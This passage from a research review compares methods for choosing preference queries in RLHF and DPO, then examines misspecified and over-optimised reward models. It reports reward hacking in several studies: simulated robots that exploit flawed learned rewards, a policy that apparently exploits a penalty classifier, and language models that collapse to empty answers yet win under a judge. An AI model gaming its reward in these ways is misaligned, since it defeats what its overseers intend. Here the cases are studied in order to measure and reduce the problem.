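- Offline training lets the starting model write all the responses. Once all the labels are in, it fits a reward model and optimises the policy.
- Periodic training repeats this process after every 25,600 labels, with the latest policy writing the new responses.
- Online training updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and two random ones form the query.
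- Information-directed exploration works like online training, but queries the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across an ensemble of 100 small networks.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

Like information gain, the selection rule avoids comparisons whose answers would be almost pure noise. In one example, the prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. Among all pairs of the sixteen responses, the ensemble's predictions varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

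The tenfold figure combines the gains from online updating and from query selection. Only the step from online training to information-directed exploration changes how the learner selects queries. Asghari and colleagues conclude that both steps bring large gains and plot them as separate curves, but they give a number only for the combined gain.

The online methods also use more computation per label. For every 64 labels, they generate 16 responses to each of 128 prompts, or 32 responses per label, compared with about four in offline training. They then train the policy mainly on the responses that the reward model ranks highest and lowest, while offline training uses random pairs. Some of the saving in labels therefore comes from extra computation. Periodic training is the same as offline training at 20,000 labels, because its first update comes after 25,600. An earlier update might have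 narrowed the gap.

Earlier versions of online training improved for a while and then got much worse. The algorithm raises or lowers a response's probability in proportion to $p-\tfrac12$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that it beats the other response. Each pair enters in both orders, so the two signals cancel out. Asghari and colleagues prevented the decline by adding a small positive number to each signal, so that training raises probabilities slightly more than it lowers them. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also prevented the decline, but gave worse results.

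The paper also projects a thousandfold saving at one million labels. This is an extrapolation, based on fitting each method's win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, the exponent $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline training. The offline curve also has to stay accurate up to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment. Under the formula, every win rate approaches 100 percent, which can't be right if the starting model already answers some prompts perfectly. If the curves level off earlier, the saving could be very different.

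### Pairs with a large gap in quality

Melikidze and colleagues used responses from 30 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a selection rule picked two of the 30 responses. A large Qwen model scored both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average became the preferred one. The researchers used these comparisons to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model.

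The second column of the table gives the average difference in the judge's score between winner and loser. The fine-tuning column gives the average gain, from a starting score of 0.506, on four tests covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. The last column gives the reward model's gain, from a starting score of 0.290, on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 for fine-tuning or 0.02 for RewardBench 2.

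| Selection rule | Gap in judge's score | Fine-tuning | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling (DTS) | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

InfoMax picks the pair with the widest confidence interval for the probability of winning. It roughly ties with random selection on reward modelling, since the difference of 0.019 is just below the threshold. DTS and MaxMinLCB score clearly below random selection on both measures. DRTS and DeltaUCB, which select for large gaps in quality, do best on both. With either method, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match a model trained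 on the full original dataset.

Much of the fine-tuning gain comes from the general chat test, which uses a language model as judge. Without that test, the average gain is still 0.083 for DRTS, compared with 0.036 for random selection. The advantage also held on three other collections of prompts.

The advantage on reward modelling is less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS gained 0.277 on average and DeltaUCB 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 for random selection. They tuned settings separately for reward modelling and fine-tuning, and these runs may have used the fine-tuning settings.

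Tuning could also have inflated the scores in the table. Each active rule was tuned by comparing twelve combinations of settings on the benchmarks themselves, while random selection had none of these settings to tune. If all twelve were equally good, picking the best of twelve noisy runs would add about 0.02 to DeltaUCB's reward modelling score and 0.04 to that of DRTS. The poor results of DTS and MaxMinLCB are more convincing because both rules had the same tuning advantage.

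Fine-tuning worked even better with the earlier method, which collects no labels and always treats the larger model's response as the preferred one. With pairs from two Qwen models of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, the fine-tuned model gained 0.137, but the reward model gained only 0.100, far less than with random pairs. So DPO's results in this setting seem to depend mostly on which texts the model trains on, not on how informative the judge's answers are.

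The training method also matters. Random selection did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, but it needed a large dataset.

| Training method | Random | DRTS | DeltaUCB | InfoMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.046 | +0.127 | +0.120 | +0.016 |
| IPO | +0.123 | +0.158 | +0.126 | −0.264 |
| SimPO | +0.166 | +0.181 | +0.175 | +0.013 |

With SimPO, DRTS beats random selection by only 0.015, which equals the standard deviation between training runs with different seeds. With IPO, training on InfoMax's data reduced the model's score on the mathematics test from 76 percent to almost zero.

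### When random pairs do as well

Oh and colleagues tested active selection in online DPO, where the model being trained also writes the responses. Their baseline picks random pairs. Their active rule, active preference learning (APL), first selects the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable. Among those, it picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, a score that DPO derives from how much more likely a response has become since training began.

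Oh and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples for each task. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to GPT-5. In each setting, they used the same judge to label the data and to measure the win rate against the starting model. To check for damage to other abilities, they measured the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. All results are averages over three runs.

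Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 settings, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The table shows some of the settings, including the most extreme. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama 3B | 86% | 79% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
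| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen 1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma 2B | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama 3B | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen 7B | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |

APL helped most clearly in the two settings where Gemma 2B, an older and weaker model, lost much of its accuracy with random pairs. In one such collapse, during a training run with Beaver, a reward model built for safety, the model's average response length fell from 206 characters to 4 after 300 steps. By step 500, all sixteen sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70 percent. In a collapse with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama 3B was asked what naphthalene does and replied with a remark about an election.

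APL didn't reliably prevent collapses. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six settings with random selection and in three with APL. The standard deviations in most of these settings are around 16 points, which is consistent with one of three runs losing nearly 30 points while the other two lost little. So the difference between APL and random selection here may be due to a few unlucky runs.

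APL also took 181 seconds for each cycle of querying and updating, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. The extra three minutes of computing would be worthwhile if APL saved a lot of human work, but here it saved none. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters, so other rules might still save queries, as might active selection with larger models.

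### Other rules compared with random selection

In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested a similar active rule, on which APL is based, also with mixed results. It did well on Gemma 2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2 7B. Their own rule did better than both random selection and the earlier rule. It applies the largest-variance criterion from optimal design, with gradients in place of hand-made features. For each pair of responses, it computes how the difference in their implicit rewards would change if the model's weights changed, and compresses the result to 8,192 numbers. It then picks the pair least like those already chosen.

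In each round, the model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the rule picked 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. Reward models trained on human preferences supplied the labels and later scored the results. The gradient rule led to higher average rewards than random selection on summaries and long answers, with three models. However, Lin and colleagues note that the selection rules tend to perform more alike with larger models and very noisy data.

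Short responses produce larger gradients, so the selection rule would have favoured them whether or not they were informative. Scaling all gradients to the same norm corrected for this, which improved the results on long answers but made little difference for summaries.

The best preference data can also depend on the model. Two versions of Gemma 2B, fine-tuned on different examples, were each trained separately on the same three sets of preferences. One of these sets gave one version its best win rate and the other its worst.

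Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule on human comparisons from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They trained only a linear reward on top of a fixed, small Gemma 2 model, 50 comparisons at a time. Over 50 runs, rewards trained with the greedy rule predicted held-out answers better than those trained with random selection or four other rules. D-optimal design learned quickly at first but then improved little. Always querying the pair with the smallest predicted difference started slowly but nearly caught up with the greedy rule.

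Each reward model also chose the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models judged the choices and on average favoured those of models trained on the greedy rule's data, although some of the confidence intervals include zero. The advantage over D-optimal design was fairly small.

Zhao and Jun tested their second algorithm, which plans queries in rounds, on artificial data with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. It settled the order of more pairs than any of the five other rules, after both 10,048 and 20,000 answers. The rule that queries the pair with the smallest predicted difference did far worse than the rest on this data. The hard pairs all tested nearly the same direction, so this rule kept querying that direction and learned little about the others.

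Han and colleagues' designs fix all pairs in advance. They report that these designs consistently needed fewer labels than common ways of choosing pairs, on synthetic problems and in DPO training on film reviews and Anthropic's conversations.

### Why the results differ

The disagreement comes partly from the different baselines. The tenfold saving is relative to offline training, where the starting model writes every response. Oh and colleagues compare APL with random pairs from the current model, so their baseline already benefits from online updating. Christiano and colleagues had also seen this benefit in Pong.

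The pool of responses matters at least as much. With 30 models of very different sizes, a rule can find a very good response and a very bad one to almost any prompt. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the DRTS experiment with smaller pools:

| Models that write the responses | Gain from fine-tuning with DRTS |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |

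With only the 15 largest models, the gain is smaller than the 0.046 gain from random pairs drawn from the full pool. The responses in online DPO all come from a single model, so they probably vary even less in quality, which would leave little room for a selection rule to help.

The training method also determines which pairs are useful. InfoMax and the rule of Asghari and colleagues both select pairs whose winner is uncertain, but InfoMax gave poor fine-tuning results and the other rule gave excellent ones. InfoMax was used with DPO, which trains the policy directly on the pairs that the judge compared. InfoMax often picked responses from small, erratic models, and even its winning responses had an average score of 3.7, compared with 4.5 for random selection. Asghari and colleagues instead use the uncertain pairs to improve a reward model, then train the policy mostly on new pairs with a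 large gap in predicted reward. Online training without a reward model performed much worse in their tests.

The two rules also measure uncertainty differently. Like DeltaUCB, InfoMax adds the separate error bars of the two rewards. In the earlier ensemble, where all three members score A higher than B by 1, this gives a range of 1 to 99.9 percent for A's chance of winning, although the variance of the predicted choice is zero. Melikidze and colleagues reduce this problem with a penalty that keeps each member's rewards close to zero.

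A similar point helps explain why APL did so poorly, although DRTS and DeltaUCB also look for large gaps. In DPO, the size of each update depends on $m$, the implicit reward of the winner minus that of the loser. A pair's weight is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The weight is 0.5 for $m=0$, 0.05 for $m=3$ and 0.95 for $m=-3$. A pair with a large implicit gap is therefore very useful if the model has the order wrong and almost useless if it has the order right. Lin and colleagues suggest that picking such pairs helps early in training, when the model makes many mistakes, and then stops helping. DRTS and DeltaUCB take the gap from a separate network. The model that trains on their pairs starts with an implicit gap of zero for every pair, so they all start with a weight of 0.5.

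Finally, DTS and MaxMinLCB were designed for low regret, which means showing good responses while learning, and low regret doesn't guarantee informative data. The responses they picked scored above 4.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for random selection. That would be an advantage if users had to read every response. When the comparisons serve only as training data, bad responses do no harm, and the model learns very little from comparing two near-perfect responses to a prompt that won't come up again.

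### Labels from models

Most of the labels in these experiments came from models, not people, and the choice of model affects the size of the savings and sometimes which method looks better. When Oh and colleagues trained Qwen 1.7B for harmlessness with Skywork, a strong reward model, as the judge, random selection had a win rate of 61 percent and APL 62 percent. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection had 85 percent and APL 66 percent. The judge that Melikidze and colleagues used agreed with human annotators on 63 percent of comparisons in a standard test, so a selection rule that works well with its labels may not work well with human ones.

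Label counts can also overstate a learner's efficiency by leaving out earlier labels. DRTS and DeltaUCB predict rewards with a network built on an existing reward model, which had already learned from many other comparisons. A designer working in a new language or a specialised field might not have such a model to start from.

Saving labels also matters less when a model supplies them. Melikidze and colleagues spent about 600 GPU hours scoring all 30 responses to every prompt, the same as they spent generating the responses. Human labels cost far more, but none of these experiments measured how much human time active selection saves. Zhao and Jun's accuracy test comes closest because it used human labels, but people had supplied all of those labels before the rule chose among them.

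## Experiments on wrong and over-optimised reward models

Needing fewer human answers only helps if optimising the fitted reward model leads to good behaviour. Optimising it can lead to bad behaviour when people don't answer in the way the learner assumes, or when the model predicts their answers well but is wrong about behaviour nobody has judged. Researchers have measured the damage from both kinds of error, mostly in simulation.

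### Do people judge results or decisions?

Most reward learning methods assume that people compare two clips by adding up the reward in each. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tests this against the assumption that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Suppose a walker loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. From the same starting point, one clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. The other assumption predicts that people will prefer the first clip, because the second leaves the walker four steps further from the goal.

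Write $V^*(s)$ for the most reward that anyone could still earn from situation $s$. If actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip that runs from $s_0$ to $s_n$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0)-\Bigl[\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_n)\Bigr]$$

Regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, so a logistic model based on regret predicts that people will choose the first clip 98 percent of the time.

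The researchers recruited participants online for a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid to find out which model fits people better. The van earns 50 dollars at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Participants learned these rules by playing, so the researchers knew the true reward function. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 answers from 50 participants remained.

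On held-out answers, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57 and the summed-reward model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Very roughly, the two models gave people's answers probabilities of 57 and 54 percent, so neither predicted the answers well. Still, among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the other model, but with 180 or more, both models always did.

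However, the researchers collected a second batch of pairs solely to improve the summed-reward model's results. Without that batch, the model led to policies worse than acting at random. A good choice of queries can thus make up for a wrong model of the person. But the researchers could choose extra pairs to address the problem because they already knew that the model was failing, which a designer usually doesn't know.

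### Mistaking advantage for reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, ask why the summed-reward model works so well in practice if it describes people poorly. If people really answer by regret, the learner that assumes summed reward ends up estimating the advantage of each action:

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

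where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the most reward that anyone could earn after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The best action has an advantage of 0 and worse actions have negative ones. If the estimate is exact, a policy that treats it as a reward function is still optimal. It is also easier to learn, because the reward for each step already shows whether the step was right. In simulation, a standard algorithm learned faster from an estimated advantage function than from the true reward function.

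The danger lies in the constant that comparisons leave open. For the walker, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. If the estimate adds a constant $c$ to both, stepping forward and back earns

$$c+(c-2)=2c-2$$

If $c$ is above 1, the walker does best by pacing back and forth forever.

Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests on small grids, comparing policies derived by treating the estimated advantage as a reward with policies that took the action with the highest estimated advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 tests. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the total reward around the most rewarding loop was positive or negative. Their remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of the task, where every step earns zero. This moved the highest estimated advantage in each situation closer to 0, but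 not all the way. Language model training usually avoids the problem because it treats each response as a separate choice, so there are no loops.

### Wrong guesses about the alternatives

A person's choice is informative only relative to what else they could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

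In the experiment, a simulated person demonstrated the best route they knew across a grid with patches of lava. The learner was given that route, but its list of the other routes the person had considered was wrong. The table shows how much reward the learner lost on average because of this error, compared with a learner that had the correct list. A negative number means the error increased the reward.

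| Who considers the best route | Routes the learner assumes the person considered | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Person and learner | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Person and learner | All the real ones and others | −0.04 |
| Person and learner | Some of the real ones and others | −0.001 |
| Learner only | All the real ones and others | 0.23 |
| Learner only | Some of the real ones and others | 2.06 |

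The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. The large average in the last row comes from rare, very large losses, and a single run with a loss of 24.7 accounts for about half of that average.

Such a disaster can happen if the person knows only two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. Suppose the set of routes the learner assumes the person chose from omits the worse route but includes several shorter ones with less lava. The chosen route is then the worst in the set, so the learner infers that the person likes lava and long walks, the opposite of the truth. If the set had included the worse route, the learner would at least have inferred that the person dislikes lava. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many alternatives rather than too few.

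Comparisons are safer in this respect because the learner has a record of which two clips it showed. The problem can return if a person overlooks something in one of them.

### The wrong kind of irrationality

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. A learner tried to infer from each person's behaviour which of 64 possible reward functions they had. When it assumed that a biased person was rational apart from random errors, its conclusions could be worse than its prior. It often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength, or a slightly different form of short-sightedness.

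The biases themselves did much less damage than modelling them wrongly. For every bias except one modelled on loss aversion, there was some strength at which a learner that knew about the bias inferred the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. A driving simulation with four possible reward functions shows why. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the learner still gave the true one a probability of about 25 percent. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them. This difference typically raised the probability to 50 percent.

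These results are compatible with Hong and colleagues' theorem. Treating a strong bias as random noise is a large error in the human model, and the theorem allows a large error in the reward when the human model has a large error.

### Accurate reward models that lead to bad policies

A reward model can rely on the wrong features even when it learns from answers with no mistakes. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, all of which a program answered correctly.

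| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

These bad policies scored higher than the good ones under the learned rewards, so they failed because of the reward models, not because they were poorly trained.

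In almost all the feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a low signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of a short distance. Both fall as the spoon nears the mouth from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon continues behind the head, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth. In the recordings of the reaching task, fast movement happened to correlate slightly with high reward, and the robot learned to spin its arm. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares such errors to those in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so a program can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin.

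Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6 to 60 percent in feeding, but only from 4 to 10 percent in reaching and from 0 to 1 percent in scratching. All the clips came from a good policy with added noise, so more clips added little information about spinning arms or spoons behind heads.

The reward models' accuracy on new comparisons was a poor guide to whether the policies had become worse. In one test, a simulated answerer that followed the Bradley–Terry model got fewer than 3 percent of answers wrong. The policies became much worse, but the reward models were as accurate on new comparisons as those trained on perfect answers.

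Changing the reward model's inputs greatly affected how well the policy performed. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds greatly improved the policy. Scratching also improved greatly once the reward model received a signal for whether the robot had just scratched the itch. In another feeding test, hiding the food from the reward model lowered success from 97 to 4 percent. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without seeing the food, so the robot needed that information only to learn what people wanted.

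To penalise unfamiliar behaviour, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate how far the policy had moved from the recordings, and subtracted a penalty based on that estimate from the reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried improved the results. The policy apparently learned to exploit the classifier as well.

### How over-optimisation grows

Over-optimisation means pushing a policy so far towards a reward model that the true reward falls while the modelled reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward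 models, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest modelled reward.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true reward, measured from its starting level, followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

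where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. The modelled reward kept rising, roughly in proportion to $d$ at larger distances. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the true reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the policy is no better than at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from results with $n$ up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

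Ordinary noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the modelled reward is the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance. Half of any gain in modelled reward is then real, so the true reward rises more slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may also favour answers that are far too long. The spoon behind the head is the same kind of error.

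Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data both raised the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. They found no simple formula for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, propose one. Their model treats the true rewards of responses as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$ and people answer $M$ comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

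$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the learner knows nothing about the rest. It can't do better than pick the best of the suitable responses among those, and the best of many Gaussian draws grows only like the square root of a logarithm.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each smaller model, they found the highest true reward that best-of-$n$ sampling reached. With the smallest reward model and error-free answers, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1 percent. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence is stronger for very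 slow growth than for the square root.

If $p=1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit by only 37 percent. A selection rule that made 30,000 comparisons as useful as 300,000 would raise it by 10 percent, so a rule that saves many labels may improve the final policy only slightly.

### Stopping early, ensembles and pessimism

The formula also suggests that each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies optimising for about 2.3 more units of KL divergence from the starting policy, and that going further risks over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that the usual KL penalty worked like stopping early, because it didn't raise the true reward at any given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. Choosing where to stop also requires some measure of the true reward, which in practice means collecting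 more human answers.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied such methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Correcting for length, an obvious feature to exploit, didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

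Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles and pessimistic adjustments can reduce over-optimisation. One of these papers, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), is subtitled "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble can't help when all its members reward the same wrong feature. Siththaranjan and colleagues' low-quantile ranking, a pessimistic adjustment, roughly halved how often the reward model preferred a harmful answer.

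### Do fresh or active queries help?

The most direct remedy is to ask people about the behaviour that the current policy actually produces. Gao and colleagues calculated what this should achieve. If the designer covers the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each time, the true reward rises by

$$\beta\,d\log k$$

Four rounds would add about $1.4\,\beta d$, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test this calculation.

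*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for language models. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the gains shrank. Restarting the policy from the base model each round was reliable but limited how far it could improve, while policies started from other points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

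Tien and colleagues had no such success with their robots. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten runs of the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old recordings, and continued training the reward model and the policy. At the end, the reward models still predicted comparisons very well, but the policies still performed poorly. A shortage of new comparisons is unlikely to be the cause, because they would have outnumbered the original ones within 16 rounds for any of the three dataset sizes. The policies may have failed to recover because they were never restarted. In the language model tests, training without a restart often prevented recovery.

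Both experiments test fresh queries, but neither tests a rule for choosing the most informative ones. A rule that chooses only from old recordings can't correct the feeding robot's error unless some of those recordings show a spoon behind the head. A rule based on disagreement may also skip such a clip if every reward model in the ensemble rates it highly. Active querying could then make matters worse by using human answers to resolve less important uncertainties.

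Zhou and Biyik's test on crowdsourced answers and Oh and colleagues' measurements of lost abilities come closest to testing active selection under a wrong model. But neither varied the error in the reward model or in the model of the person while keeping everything else the same, so we can't tell from them whether active querying makes a given error more or less harmful.

Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive querying to future work, but we can use their model to estimate roughly how much it could add. Rewards in the model are independent, so earlier answers reveal nothing about a response that nobody has compared. The upper limit should therefore still hold, though adaptive querying could bring some improvement below it. If answers are error-free and every response suits the prompt, a knockout tournament finds the best of $M+1$ responses with $M$ comparisons, while the paper's fixed plan ranks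 only about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. For large $M$, the tournament would multiply the gain by about 1.4. Real responses resemble each other, so a selection rule can use comparisons of some responses to learn about others, but a wrong feature can also mislead the reward model about many responses at once.
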